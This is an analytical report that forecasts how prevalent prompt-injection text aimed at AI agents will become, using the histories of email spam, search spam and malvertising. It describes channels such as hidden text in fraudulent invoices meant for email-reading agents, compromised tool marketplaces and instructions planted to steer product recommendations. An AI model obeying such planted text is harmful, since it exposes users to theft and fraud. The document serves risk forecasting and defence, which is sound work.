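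This probably did not end the easy phase of AI text. Google released four spam updates in the first nine months of 2026, and *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content* (Montti, 2026) describes the August one as aimed at mass-generated AI text. In December, *The Panda-Style Update Happened* (Taylor, 2026) compared Google's November ranking update to Panda because it reduced the visibility of whole sections of sites built from templates. iPullRank's *The Vicious Cycle of SEO* summarizes a talk by Lily Ray, an SEO consultant, who sees the whole history as a repeating cycle in which consultants find and share a tactic, others briefly rush to use it, and Google shuts it down with an update.

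### How much spam the crawlers found

The best early estimates come from researchers who judged samples of crawled pages by hand. The first two rows below are from *Spam, Damn Spam, and Statistics* (Fetterly, Manasse and Najork, 2004), as reported in the taxonomy. The third is from a study by Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and a colleague.

| Date of crawl | Size of crawl | Sample judged by hand | Spam |
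|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2002 | 429 million pages | 535 pages | 6.9% |
| November 2002 to February 2003 | 150 million pages | 751 pages | 8.1% |
| August 2003 | 31 million sites | 748 sites | 18% of sites |
| August 2004 | 105 million pages | 17,168 English pages | 13.8% |

The table cannot establish that web spam doubled in two years, although it seems to have. Each of the first two figures has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference between them could easily be chance. The last figure, 13.8%, is conservative because it comes from Microsoft's MSN Search, whose crawler favored well-connected pages and already discarded some spam. It also covers only English pages. Ntoulas and colleagues estimated that about 25% of French pages and 22% of German pages were spam. The share ranged from none of the sampled .edu pages to about 70% of .biz pages.

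The 18% is closer to the share of PageRank that spam sites had captured than to the share of sites that were spam. The researchers divided the sites into 20 groups that each held 5% of all PageRank, then drew 50 sites from each group. The top group contained 86 sites and the bottom one 5 million, so the sample leans heavily toward prominent sites. Even in the second group, which contained 665 highly ranked sites, nearly a fifth were spam. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's own estimate for the whole web was 10% to 15%.

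Google's later figures are much larger and harder to interpret. Google (2020) reported discovering more than 25 billion spammy pages a day in 2019, and the figure for 2020 was 40 billion. It did not say how many pages it discovered in total, so neither figure shows what share were spam. Google then switched to counting sites. SpamBrain identified nearly six times as many spam sites in 2021 as in 2020, and Google (2023) reported another fivefold increase in 2022, for a rise of almost thirtyfold in two years.

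Most of that rise probably reflects a better detector. After Google trained SpamBrain to recognize sites involved in link spam, it found 50 times as many of them as in its previous link-spam update, which doesn't mean that link spam itself had grown fiftyfold. A company that improves its detector for planted instructions will see a similar jump in detections.

### What reached the results

Through all of this, Google's estimate of how much spam its users encountered hardly changed. Every year from 2019 to 2022, it said that more than 99% of visits or searches were free of spam. Google keeps some spam pages out of its index when it first crawls them, checks indexed pages again when they match a search, and has staff deal with some of the spam that remains.

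Ntoulas and colleagues built a classifier that used only the content of pages. It caught 2,037 of the 2,364 spam pages in their sample and wrongly flagged 199 of the 14,804 legitimate ones. A search engine using this filter alone, and dropping every flagged page, would keep 14,932 pages, of which 327 (2.2%) would be spam. Spam's share of the index would then be about a sixth of its share of the crawl.

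Ranking can also concentrate manipulative pages. For *Is Google Getting Worse?* (2024), Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues ran 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" about every two weeks for most of a year, ending in September 2023, and saved the top 20 results. They looked for affiliate links, which earn a page's owner a commission on sales.

| Source of pages | Pages with affiliate links |
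|---|---|
| Large sample of the web (ClueWeb22) | 2.35% |
| Same searches on a simple research search engine | 18% |
| Google (through Startpage, a privacy service) | 29% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% |
| Bing | 42% |

Affiliate pages were thus 12 times as common in Google's results as on the web at large. Much of this difference comes from the type of search, since people who ask for product reviews get pages that sell products. Even in the research engine, which ranks pages by their words alone, 18% of results were affiliate pages. The rest of the difference could come from SEO aimed at the big search engines, though those engines also index different pages and returned more reviews.

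A page with affiliate links isn't necessarily spam. Of the 45 sites that appeared most often in Google's results, the researchers classed 4 as outright spam and 7 as review farms. Bing did worse, with 14 spam sites out of 62. Google told Fortune (2024) that the study looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect the overall quality of its search. That is a fair objection to the paper's title, but manipulation pays best in product searches.

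Google made 11 substantial changes to its ranking during the study. Spam sites often vanished after an update, but affiliate pages slowly recovered until the next one. The data end before Google's March 2024 policies, so they cannot show how much spam reaches the results today.

A forecaster therefore needs to know how search ranking affects planted instructions, as well as how common they are in a crawl. If ranking filtered them as well as Google says it filters spam, which falls from roughly 14% of pages to under 1% of visits, 8 affected pages per million in the crawl would become fewer than 0.6 per million among the pages people visit. If ranking concentrated them as it did affiliate pages, they would become about 100 per million. Both ratios are crude, and the first combines figures from different decades. But the range shows that ranking could matter more than several years of growth.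 It also suggests that an agent shopping for its user may encounter far more manipulation than one looking up a train timetable.

### An open trade

Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina defined spam as any action meant to raise a page's ranking without improving its true value, and concluded that most SEO consultants were spammers by that definition. The consultants, who worked openly under their own names, objected. Search Engine Roundtable, in *Web Spam (spamdexing) Taxonomy* (2004), asked whether a company that added a keyword to its page title would be a spammer. WordStream (2010), a marketing software company, joked that the definition made SEO consultants the enemy, if not criminals.

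Apart from hacking, most of these techniques broke a search engine's rules but no criminal law. The usual penalty was a lower ranking or removal from the results. In 2019 Google sent site owners about 4.3 million messages related to penalties that its staff had imposed by hand.

Google's rules allow sites to buy and sell links, which it accepts as a normal part of the web's economy, as long as the links are labelled so that they don't affect rankings. In the European Economic Area, Google doesn't apply the manual penalty it uses elsewhere when a site breaks its policy on borrowed reputation. It can only rank the offending section separately from the rest of the site. Eligible sites can appeal, and then take the dispute to mediation.

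Police raids and botnet takedowns played little part in the history of search spam, and the same will probably be true of promotional text aimed at AI. A ranking penalty can work well against a business that has a name to protect and depends on search traffic, but it does less to discourage the next business, which can legally hire a consultant and try a newer technique.

Measurements of Chinese search spam, however, found that most of the promoted content was for gambling, counterfeit goods and unlicensed pharmacies, and at most a fifth was for ordinary commerce. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites these earlier measurements as a contrast to its own study of text written for AI assistants, which found nearly the reverse.

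### Getting an assistant to recommend a product

Businesses now pay for generative engine optimization (GEO), which means writing and placing content so that AI assistants will cite it or recommend a product. Tang and colleagues ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor, then used the accounts that published them to trace a wider network on three Chinese platforms. They collected articles from 1,985 accounts and classed 466,357 of the articles as paid promotion. Of the articles for lesser-known clients, 96% promoted ordinary goods and services.

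They then put shoppers' questions to nine assistants. Between 4.5% and 20% of the retrievable pages that the assistants cited came from the network. The lower figure counts only pages by known network accounts, while the higher one includes every page that mentions the client, even genuine coverage. In a separate test, eight assistants named the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%. These rates don't show that the articles caused the recommendations, since the assistants might have named some of the clients anyway. A Chinese consumer-rights broadcast in March 2026 offers better evidence of cause, though only for one case, because it involved a product that did not exist. Within days, a GEO service got major assistants to recommend the product as the best in its category.

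The network uses familiar methods, mass-producing articles as content farms did and publishing them on established platforms to benefit from their reputation. Its main format is a ranked list with the client at the top. Such lists grew from 16% to 57% of promotional articles on its main accounts between 2024 and 2025. Hidden text has also returned. Walsh (2026), in *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years*, points to a US court filing that contained white-on-white text, an old SEO trick.

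A flattering list contains no instruction, however, so it does not count as a planted instruction, and phrase searches will not find it. Such lists may even limit the number of planted instructions, since a company that can get recommended by publishing a list has less reason to risk hiding a command.

Commands aimed at the model have worked in experiments. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of the field, highlights a test by Nestaas and colleagues on commercial systems, in which such text raised the rate at which an assistant recommended a fictitious camera from 34.0% to 59.4%. The researchers controlled the pages and the products have changed since, so the test shows that the weakness existed but doesn't give a current success rate. Results also depend on how researchers measure them. *GEO-Bench* (2026) found that the evaluation script alone could change a method's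 measured gain fivefold.

In May 2026 Google clarified that its existing spam policies also cover AI answers in its search engine (PPC Land, 2026). *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds* (Rijo, 2026) describes Ray's test of 100 searches for business software. When Google's AI answers cited a "best of" page on which a company had ranked itself first, they left that company out of the recommendation 83% of the time. Ray has a commercial interest in the subject because she advises companies that Google has penalized, but the finding suggests that an assistant can use a biased page without adopting its conclusion.

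Defenses against traditional search spam may not fully protect AI search engines. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (2026) cites research in which the retrieval stage of AI search engines removed traditional SEO spam, but text written to influence the model still worked. A filter trained on stuffed keywords and link farms won't necessarily detect one persuasive sentence on an otherwise normal page.

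### When the reader can act

Search spam, like email spam, earns money only when a person decides to buy, which gives the search engine time to correct a bad ranking. An AI agent that can spend money or access files may act on a planted instruction before anyone checks it.

Demotion also protects an agent less than it protects a person. Moving a page from third place to fortieth hides it from most human searchers, but an agent that reads 50 pages for a task could still reach it. The other 49 pages can outweigh a promotional page, but an instruction to send a file to an outside address succeeds if the agent obeys it once. Messages and shared documents don't go through search ranking, so decades of work on ranking don't protect an agent that reads its user's mail.

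On the open web, thieves who push their pages up the search results, as in the Zscaler campaigns, face the same filters and updates as other search spammers. But a business that loses its ranking may lose years of investment in its site, while a thief who needs only a few payments can abandon the page and start another.

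## Malicious advertising: a small share with large reach

A thief who can't get a page to rank well can buy an ad on someone else's page. Virus Bulletin's *The murky waters of the Internet* (2013) describes an early example of malvertising from September 2009, when an ad on the New York Times website sent readers to a site hosting malware.

### How an ad reaches a page

Sites that carry ads, called publishers, seldom choose each ad themselves. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *Knowing Your Enemy*, describe the usual sequence:

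1. The publisher puts a short piece of code, called an ad tag, in its page.
2. When someone opens the page, the tag makes their browser request an ad from an ad network.
3. The network returns an ad or resells the space to another network, which may resell it again.
4. The last buyer sends the ad, which can include program code, directly to the visitor's browser.

The publisher may deal only with the first network, and neither necessarily sees what the last buyer sends. An attacker can enter the chain by posing as an advertiser, or by setting up an ad network and buying space from a larger one. Either way, the attacker reaches visitors to a popular, trusted site without breaking into it.

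Li and colleagues traced one such chain from June 2011. The home page of freeonlinegames.com called Google's ad service, which led to Google's DoubleClick exchange and then to adsloader.com, an ad network the attackers had set up under a name much like a real company's. That network displayed an ordinary image but also loaded an invisible frame that sent some visitors to a fake virus scanner. The campaign affected 65 publishers' pages in two months.

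### Three crawls

*All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (Provos, Mavrommatis and colleagues, 2008) reports on a ten-month search of billions of web addresses for pages that install malware on a visitor's computer. Of the sites that led to malware, 2% did so through ads. When the researchers weighted the sites by how often they appeared in Google's search results, that share rose to 12%. Ads run on popular sites, so a site with a malicious ad appeared about six times as often as the average infected site.

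The infections from ads came in "sudden short-lived spikes". An ad network can place an ad on thousands of sites almost at once and remove it just as fast, while the owners of hacked sites have to clean up one by one. Half of the ad chains had more than six redirects, and one ran from a Dutch radio station's website through companies in Germany, the United States and the Netherlands to an attack site in Austria.

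Li and colleagues visited the home pages of the 90,000 most popular sites every three days from June to October 2011, loading each page three times per visit. Of the 53,100 pages with ads, 617 (just over 1%) led to something malicious at least once. About a tenth of those detections were false alarms, and many of the rest were click fraud, which cheats advertisers rather than visitors, so the chance of meeting a dangerous ad on any one visit was far below 1%. Reselling played a large part, since only 8 of the 101 malicious chains that ran through DoubleClick went directly from there to a malicious site.

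Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues collected 673,596 distinct ads over three months for *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (2014) and recorded 6,601 malicious incidents, or 0.98%. The percentage counts each ad once, whether one person saw it or a million did. The sample may also overrepresent bad sites, since it included pages that an antivirus company had seen behaving maliciously.

The 10,000 most popular sites carried 82.3% of the malicious ads, but they also carried 76.6% of all ads, so attackers seem to have gone wherever the audience was. Ad networks differed much more, and on some of them more than a third of the ads were malicious.

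### A share that stayed low

The recent figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Confiant sells publishers software that blocks bad ads, AppHarbr sells similar software for mobile apps, and Google sells ads.

Confiant has the longest series, which counts ad views on tens of thousands of large sites and apps and covered more than a trillion views in 2025. Its *Malvertising & Ad Quality Index* (2025) gives the annual rates up to 2024, and the 2026 edition adds 2025. Mobile Marketing Reads' *Report finds malicious ads appear nearly three times more often* gives AppHarbr's figures, from a sample of 25 billion ads.

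| Source | Period | What it counted | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | June to October 2011 | Home pages with ads, affected at least once | just over 1% |
| Zarras and colleagues | Three months (published 2014) | Distinct ads | 1% |
| Confiant | 2020 | Ad views | 0.14% |
| Confiant | 2021 | Ad views | 0.11% |
| Confiant | 2022 | Ad views | 0.21% |
| Confiant | 2023 | Ad views | 0.26% |
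| Confiant | 2024 | Ad views | 0.21% |
| Confiant | 2025 | Ad views | 0.32% |
| AppHarbr | November 2025 to January 2026 | Ads in mobile games | 1.7% |
| AppHarbr | November 2025 to January 2026 | Ads in other apps | 0.6% |

The rate of security violations in Confiant's data nearly tripled between 2021 and 2025, but only to about one ad view in 300. By comparison, spam grew from 8% of email to nearly 90% in nine years. Confiant calls the 2025 level a new baseline rather than a spike and says that risk rose every quarter, but its quarterly rates are all between 0.31% and 0.33%. Confiant widened its definition of a security violation for the latest edition, but this probably explains little of the rise, because the previous edition already reported 0.32% for the first half of 2025.

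Google's totals are large but don't show what share of ads are malicious. Google blocked or removed 8.3 billion ads in 2025, including 602 million for violations closely associated with scams, according to its *2025 Ads Safety Report*. The rest include trademark disputes and other matters unrelated to malware. EMARKETER's *Google deploys Gemini to tighten ad enforcement while protecting legitimate advertisers* reports that the total was 63% higher than in 2024. The increase could mean more bad ads, better detection or both.

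Google says it stopped over 99% of these ads before anyone saw them. Yet in Confiant's data for the first half of 2025, Google had the highest violation rate of the 13 largest exchanges, at 1.46% of ad views. Both figures can be right, because Google counts ads and Confiant counts views. One percent of 8.3 billion ads is 83 million, and each ad that gets through can be viewed any number of times.

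Cost probably explains much of the difference from email. Spammers could send ten times as many messages for almost nothing, but malicious advertisers pay for views or clicks and have to outbid legitimate businesses. An attacker who responds to better filters by buying many more ads could soon run out of money. Ad networks can also remove a bad ad everywhere at once, which ends the attacker's return on it.

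### From exploits to scams

Many early attacks relied on exploit kits, software packages that check a visitor's browser for known flaws and use one of them to install malware without a click. In the 2011 crawl, more than half of the malware cases Microsoft's scanner detected involved a kit called Blackhole. A later kit, Angler, became the leading one, and the security research group Cisco Talos called it the best on the market.

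These kits depended on flaws in browsers and in add-ons such as Flash and Java. Adobe stopped supporting Flash at the end of 2020, and by then browser makers had made silent infection much harder. Attackers kept using ads, but these changes led them to deceive people instead of exploiting software flaws. In an attack called ClickFix, a fake verification prompt tricks users into running malicious code themselves. Other ads use AI-generated video of public figures to promote fraudulent investments. By mid-2025, phishing and scams made up nearly half of the bad ads that Confiant found.

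### Mass exposure in March 2016

A small advertising company let its web domain, brentsmedia.com, expire in January 2016. Someone else registered it on March 6, according to TechRadar's *Angler malvertising campaign hooks visitors to big-name websites*. SC Media reported that three researchers at the security company Trustwave, Chechik, Kenin and Kogan, had noticed several well-known sites still fetching a file from the domain whenever they loaded ads. This gave the new owner access to those sites' visitors for the price of a domain name.

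Within days, malicious ads were sending visitors from msn.com, nytimes.com, bbc.com, aol.com and nfl.com to the Angler kit. SecurityWeek's *Malvertising Campaign Hits Top Global Websites* reports that the campaign exposed tens of thousands of people in a few days. Softpedia put the affected sites' combined monthly audience at over 2.4 billion, counting people once for each site they visit. One ad network stopped the ads within an hour of Trustwave's warning, but another did not reply. Several security companies reported attacks that week, and they may not all have been describing the same campaign.

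Malicious ads shown on Yahoo's website between December 31, 2013 and January 4, 2014 may have done more damage. Zarras and colleagues cite an estimate that the ads infected about 27,000 computers an hour, assuming that 9% of exposed visitors were infected.

An annual average can hide days with far more malicious ads. Confiant's *Malvertising and Ad Quality Index 2024* gives both the average and the worst day for each large exchange. On one exchange, malicious ads averaged 0.29% of all ads for the year but reached 11.45% on May 14. If the exchange delivered the same number of ads every day, about 11% of its malicious ads for the year appeared on that day.

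### Vetting and cloaking

Ad networks check ads before and after they run. Google's *Prevent malware in ad content* says that Google regularly scans all ads, forbids resale to companies it hasn't certified, and suspends a buyer for at least three months if an ad contains malware. Google suspended 24.9 million advertiser accounts in 2025, down from 39.2 million in 2024. It also says it made 80% fewer mistaken suspensions, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that fewer criminals applied.

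Attackers avoid detection mainly by cloaking, which means showing malicious content only to selected visitors. In the 2011 campaign, adsloader.com never sent a visitor from the same internet address to the next stage twice, and that stage showed nothing malicious to visitors from Amazon's cloud computers, where a security scanner might run. The fake scanner attacked only people using one old version of Internet Explorer. Google's Safe Browsing service caught 11 of the campaign's 84 fake scanner sites and none of its more than 24 ad networks.

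Cloaking is still the main reason the ad network PropellerAds suspends advertisers. In its *Ads Safety Report Q1 2026* (2026), cloaking accounts for 68.1% of suspended advertisers, compared with 10.5% for malware and 4.4% for fake identity documents. Some attackers also behave well until a network trusts them. Malwarebytes' *Large Malvertising Campaign Goes (Almost) Undetected* (2015) describes a group that posed as legitimate advertisers, submitted clean ads and hid the malicious redirects so well that the campaign ran almost undisturbed for nearly three weeks.

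Identity checks make it harder for banned advertisers to return under a new name. Google reports in *Gemini is stopping harmful ads before Australians ever see them* that 98% of the ads Australians saw in 2025 came from advertisers whose identity it had verified. That figure doesn't show how many of the bad ads that still got through came from verified accounts. Identity checks also do little when a criminal takes over someone else's account or campaign, and Confiant blames a hijacked campaign for Google's high rate in early 2025.

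Results vary widely between companies that face the same attackers. Confiant found a 300-fold gap in the first half of 2025 between the cleanest large exchange, at 0.005%, and Google, at 1.46%. Companies also differ in how quickly they stop threats. In 2024, one exchange cut the average time a threat stayed active from a month to a week, which limits the harm from attacks that get past the first review.

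### Where agents face the same pattern

Marketplaces for agent tools and skills closely resemble ad networks. A reviewer decides what gets in, a listing gains credibility from the marketplace, and one popular item can reach many users. The cloned skills that gained credential-stealing code in a later update got past review much as the clean ads of 2015 did. But a listing doesn't cost more each time someone downloads it, so attackers avoid the expense that probably held back malicious ads. A skill may also stay on users' machines after the marketplace removes it, whereas an ad disappears when the network pulls it.

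Sponsored search results resemble malvertising even more closely, because the attacker pays for placement and an intermediary can vet the buyer. An agent that shops for its user may read many of these results. Criminals have already discussed planting instructions in ads, and at least one scam page has included text aimed at AI ad reviewers.

Product reviews also let a stranger put text on a trusted page without hacking it. But a review normally appears on only one product's page, so an attacker needs many reviews, or one very popular product, to reach many agents. Email and calendar invitations are closer to spam.

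For channels with intermediaries, a forecaster should estimate how much rates vary between intermediaries as well as the average. Confiant's industry average of 0.32% was 64 times the rate on the cleanest exchange and less than a quarter of the rate on Google's. An agent that installs tools from a single marketplace depends on how well that marketplace vets them.

Bursts also need their own estimate. The example fleet has 500 encounters and $200 in expected losses a day. If its encounters varied as much from day to day as the malicious ads on the exchange with the bad day in May 2024, its worst day of the year would bring about 19,700 encounters, 197 successful attacks and $7,900 in losses. That is nearly eight times the $1,000 threshold, even though the average for the year stayed at $200 a day. Occasional measurements would probably miss such a day. Four one-day scans spread over a year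 have about a 3% chance of catching a three-day burst.

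## Turning the evidence into a forecast

Email spam, search spam and malvertising grew to very different sizes, so a forecast for planted instructions depends largely on which of them the forecaster uses as a model.

### Three histories compared

| | Email spam | Search spam | Malvertising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First known abuse | 1978, then the green card ads of 1994 | Before the first counts in 2002 | By 2008 |
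| Steep growth | 2002 | Unknown (already 6.9% of pages in 2002) | None on record |
| Highest measured share | 89.1% of email in a year (2010) | 13.8% of English pages in a crawl (2004) | 0.32% of ad views in a year (2025) |
| What set off growth | Nearly free sending, botnets, sales commissions | Customers arriving from search engines, cheap hosting | Resale of ad space, exploit kits |
| What held it back | Filters at large mail providers, loss of botnets and banks | Ranking updates and penalties | The price of each view, vetting, quick removal |
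| Who did it | Small advertisers, then botnet operators and pharmacy affiliates | Ordinary businesses and their consultants, some hackers | Criminals posing as advertisers |

Of the three, only email has a recorded takeoff. Its peak is about 280 times the peak for ads, so an average of all three would not describe any of them.

Spam's delay before steep growth is not much help either. It was 24 years counting from 1978, or 8 counting from 1994. Researchers demonstrated planted instructions in 2023, so the same delays would put steep growth in 2047 or 2031. But the 1978 advertiser reached only about 400 people because hardly anyone had email. Growth depends on how many worthwhile targets exist, and agents already have millions of users.

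The histories are more useful for explaining why the sizes differ. Email had the lowest costs and the fewest checks, advertising had the highest costs and the most checks, and search was in between. By that reasoning, planted instructions have the most room to grow in email and calendar invitations, less on web pages, and the least in ads and well-run tool marketplaces.

Planted instructions are at an early stage by any of these standards. The example fleet's rate of 10 per million pages is 0.001%, while spam was already 8% of email in 2001. Google's 32% quarterly rise is equivalent to growth of 3.04 times a year, and at that rate planted instructions would take about eight years to reach 8% of pages.

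### The cases that people forget

These three cases are a biased reference class because people study them for abuse that became famous. Few measurements exist for kinds of abuse that faded, so a forecaster has to search for those cases.

For example, Mac malware arrived years after the first warnings, and thieves had little reason to adopt a method for using stolen European bank cards without a PIN.

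Phone worms are a third case. Cabir, which spread between Nokia phones over Bluetooth, appeared in 2004 and led to warnings of epidemics like those on PCs. *Understanding the Spreading Patterns of Mobile Phone Viruses* (Wang, González and colleagues, 2009) explained why none had happened. Bluetooth worms spread only as fast as people moved, which left time to respond. Worms sent by picture message could infect every vulnerable phone within hours, but only if one operating system had a large enough share of the market. The paper predicted a serious threat once a system reached that share. Android and iOS became very popular, yet criminals targeting phones have relied mostly on fraudulent texts and apps, and no phone worm has matched the big PC outbreaks.

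A rough calculation shows how much the choice of cases matters. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a probability from a handful of cases, is:

**probability = (cases that grew large + 1) ÷ (all cases + 2)**

With three cases out of three, the rule gives 80%. Adding Macs, bank cards and phones as cases that stayed small or came late lowers that to 4/8, or 50%. Malvertising arguably stayed small too, and counting it that way gives 3/8, or 38%. Nobody drew these six cases at random, so none of the percentages is a real forecast. But they show that a forecaster can move the answer from "very likely" to "probably not" by remembering three more cases and reclassifying one.

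### Growth with and without a ceiling

The simplest model is exponential growth:

**P(t) = P₀ × gᵗ**

Prevalence after t years is P₀ × gᵗ, where P₀ is today's prevalence and g is the growth factor per year. This forecast needs only two counts made in the same way. With P₀ at 10 per million and g at 3.04, prevalence reaches 92 per million after two years.

Exponential growth has no limit, so the model eventually gives impossible results. In this example, it predicts that every page on the web will contain a planted instruction after about ten and a half years. A good early fit can mislead, as it did with spam, where a forecast of tripling every year was nearly right for 2004 but far too high by 2012.

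A logistic model grows almost exponentially at first, then slows as it approaches a ceiling K:

**P(t) = K ÷ (1 + (K/P₀ − 1) × g⁻ᵗ)**

Growth is fastest at the midpoint, where prevalence is half the ceiling, K. The time until then is ln(K/P₀ − 1) ÷ ln g. If the ceiling is 1% of pages, or 10,000 per million, the midpoint is ln 999 ÷ ln 3.04, or 6.2 years away.

The table compares that ceiling with two taken from the histories of malvertising (0.32%) and email spam (89%). All figures in the table are planted instructions per million pages.

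| Years from now | No ceiling | Ceiling 0.32% | Ceiling 1% | Ceiling 89% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92 | 90 | 91 | 92 |
| 4 | 850 | 670 | 780 | 850 |
| 6 | 7,800 | 2,300 | 4,400 | 7,800 |
| 10 | 670,000 | 3,200 | 9,900 | 380,000 |

The ceiling hardly affects a two-year forecast but almost entirely determines a ten-year one. It cannot be estimated from early data, because curves with different ceilings start out almost identical. The model also fails if the ceiling moves, or if prevalence falls after its peak, as it did for spam.

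Over two years, the growth rate is a much bigger source of error than the shape of the curve. If Google's counts were around a hundred, annual growth could be anywhere from 1.07 to 8.6 times. The forecast after two years would then range from 11 to 740 per million, so there is little point in debating the curve's shape until someone has measured the growth rate properly.

### A model with the attacker in it

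Both growth models extend a past trend without asking why it exists. A driver-based model starts from what attackers can earn:

**M = n × s × v**

Here n is the number of pages that agents read, s is the attack success rate, and v is the attacker's gain per success. M is therefore what attackers would earn if every page contained a planted instruction. Let T be the level of M at which attacking agents starts to beat attacking people, much like O'Donnell's threshold for Macs. Below T, prevalence stays at a background level B, made up of experiments and the odd crude attempt. Above T:

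**P = B × M ÷ T**

Prevalence rises in proportion to M because new attackers keep joining until the last of them only breaks even.

Suppose, with invented figures, that B is 0.1 theft texts per million pages and T is four times today's M. The example fleet now encounters 5 such texts a day. The number of pages agents read doubles every year, and so does the gain per success. The result then depends on how fast developers improve their defenses:

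| Success rate each year | M each year | M reaches T | Theft texts per million pages after 4 years | Fleet's encounters per day after 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to a quarter | Stays level | Never | 0.1 | 80 |
| Halves | Doubles | After 2 years | 0.4 | 320 |
| Stays the same | Quadruples | After 1 year | 6.4 | 5,120 |

In this model, better defense reduces both the share of encounters that succeed and the number of criminals who try. If 0.1% of encounters succeed today and that rate stays the same, the fleet would have about five successful thefts a day four years from now, compared with one every 50 days if the rate halves each year.

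Proofpoint and Google both describe a rise in M. Proofpoint expects more criminals to go after AI systems as they get a richer set of applications to target. Google says AI systems were poor targets in the past partly because they often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably, even when an attack worked.

Forecasting is difficult because it requires data on how many agents can spend money or send files, how much a successful attack earns, and how often attacks succeed against agents in use. T is even harder to estimate because it depends on the profits of other crimes. Google Cloud expected ransomware, data theft and extortion to be the most financially disruptive cybercrime of 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). Its forecast is about damage rather than criminals' income, but it suggests that skilled attackers have had good alternatives to targeting agents.

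The model can also predict the wrong direction for the effect of defense, because it leaves out spammers' tendency to send more mail when filters improve. For email, falling success rates could raise the number of attempts, at least for a while.

### Scenarios for the example fleet

The fleet's operators care about how often their agents encounter planted instructions, which depends on the number of tasks as well as prevalence. If prevalence rises 3.04 times a year and the number of tasks doubles each year, encounters rise about 6.1 times a year. Expected harm would then reach the earlier safety case's $1,000 threshold, five times the current level, in less than 11 months.

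The scenarios below assume that tasks double every year, while the attack success rate stays at 1% and each success causes $40 of harm. The slow scenario assumes that planted instructions grow by a factor of 1.52 a year, the upper bound on growth for planted text of all kinds in the year to October 2025.

| Scenario, after two years | Per million pages | Encounters per day | Expected harm per day |
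|---|---|---|---|
| Today, for comparison | 10 | 500 | $200 |
| Prevalence does not change | 10 | 2,000 | $800 |
| Slow growth | 23 | 4,600 | $1,850 |
| Exponential growth at 3.04 times a year | 92 | 18,400 | $7,400 |
| The same, plus a tenfold step | 922 | 184,000 | $74,000 |

The logistic model with a 1% ceiling gives practically the same result as the exponential one at this range, so it doesn't need its own row.

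The forecast includes a step change because smooth curves leave out sudden events that matter a great deal. Spam's share of email rose about fivefold in 2002, and the McColo shutdown cut the volume of spam by more than half almost overnight. Planted instructions might jump if a popular agent gains the power to make payments by default, or if someone releases a free tool that plants them effectively. Steps can also go downward, for example if a search engine demotes thousands of manipulative pages in one update.

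The possibility of a step raises the average forecast much more than the median. If the chance of a tenfold step is 20% a year, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.8², or 36%. Allowing for one step at most, the median forecast is still 92 per million, but the average is 0.64 × 92 + 0.36 × 922, or about 390. Expected harm depends on the average, so an operator who plans around the median would underestimate it by a factor of about four.

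### Different kinds of text need different forecasts

A more basic flaw in the exponential scenario is that it applies Google's 32% rise to all planted instructions, including pranks and copyright notices, although Google measured that rise only in malicious text. Different people write each kind for different purposes, so there is no reason to expect all of them to grow at the same rate.

The next table splits the 10 per million into four kinds, loosely following the counts by Khodayari and colleagues. The last growth rate is Google's, and the others are invented.

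| Kind of text | Per million now | Growth per year | Per million after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pranks, junk and unexplained text | 5.0 | 1.2 times | 7.2 |
| Publishers' defensive text | 3.9 | 1.5 times | 8.8 |
| Promotion | 1.0 | 2 times | 4.0 |
| Theft, fraud and sabotage | 0.1 | 3.04 times | 0.9 |
| **Total** | **10.0** | **1.45 times** | **20.9** |

Dangerous text grows ninefold here, while the total only doubles and stays within the 1.52 ceiling. Anyone who tracked only the total would miss the growth in the dangerous text, which is the part that causes financial losses.

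Prank instructions spread when people copy them and disappear when people redesign their pages, regardless of what agents can do. A reasonable forecast is that their number will not change, with a wide margin of error in both directions.

Publishers write defensive text because they object to AI systems copying their work. Khodayari and colleagues found notices about personal information on 1,501 hosts and notices about copyright on 357. The copyright group had more texts per host, which the researchers think fits larger content providers. Defensive text should grow with scraping and copyright disputes, and could shrink if AI companies reliably honored a simpler way of opting out. A logistic curve seems reasonable because the number of publishers is limited and each needs to set up its notice only once.

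Search spam is the natural comparison for planted text that promotes something, so such text would probably grow in similar bursts. The web scan found 1,040 texts on just 35 hosts that promoted content or products, and 502 on 85 hosts that demanded positive reviews. Shopping and job-listing sites had raised rates of planted text, even among fairly popular sites, while banking and air travel sites had lower rates. A forecast for a shopping agent should therefore start higher than one for an agent that books flights.

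Theft and fraud call for the driver-based model, and increasingly for data from outside the open web. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the email security company Sublime Security observed on October 22, 2026. The attackers sent fake invoices for around $88,000, mostly to financial controllers, with made-up reply chains and a 10% discount that was about to expire. These are ordinary invoice fraud tactics, but the messages also contained invisible text meant for AI agents that summarize or act on email. The fake Python documentation site similarly targeted both AI agents and people, as Mascellino notes that it also tried to scam human developers.

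When fraudsters add planted instructions to existing types of fraud, the volume of that fraud is a better starting point for a forecast than a web crawl. Suppose that one in 10,000 messages an agent reads is invoice fraud, and 1% of the fraudulent messages contain a planted instruction in hidden text. The agent then encounters one planted instruction per million messages. If other fraudsters copy the technique and the share rises to 20%, the rate increases twentyfold, even if the number of fraudsters and the volume of fraud stay the same.

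### Signs that the rate is about to change

Some signs should appear before losses rise. The thresholds here are judgment calls, but each is specific enough to check.

| Indicator | Latest reading | Threshold for revising the theft forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Tool prices | Subscriptions from about $150 a month (July 2026) | A seller works for a share of the proceeds, or three sellers charge under $50 |
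| Template reuse | Data-theft texts of all kinds on 10 hosts | One theft or payment template on 100 unrelated hosts |
| Confirmed losses | None matching the sum demanded on the fake license page | Ten in a quarter, each backed by wallet or bank records |
| Share aimed at payments | 6.2% of texts in Unit 42's records | 12% in the same records, with the number of texts rising too |
| Hidden text in ordinary fraud | Isolated campaigns | 1% of the phishing emails that one large mail filter blocks |

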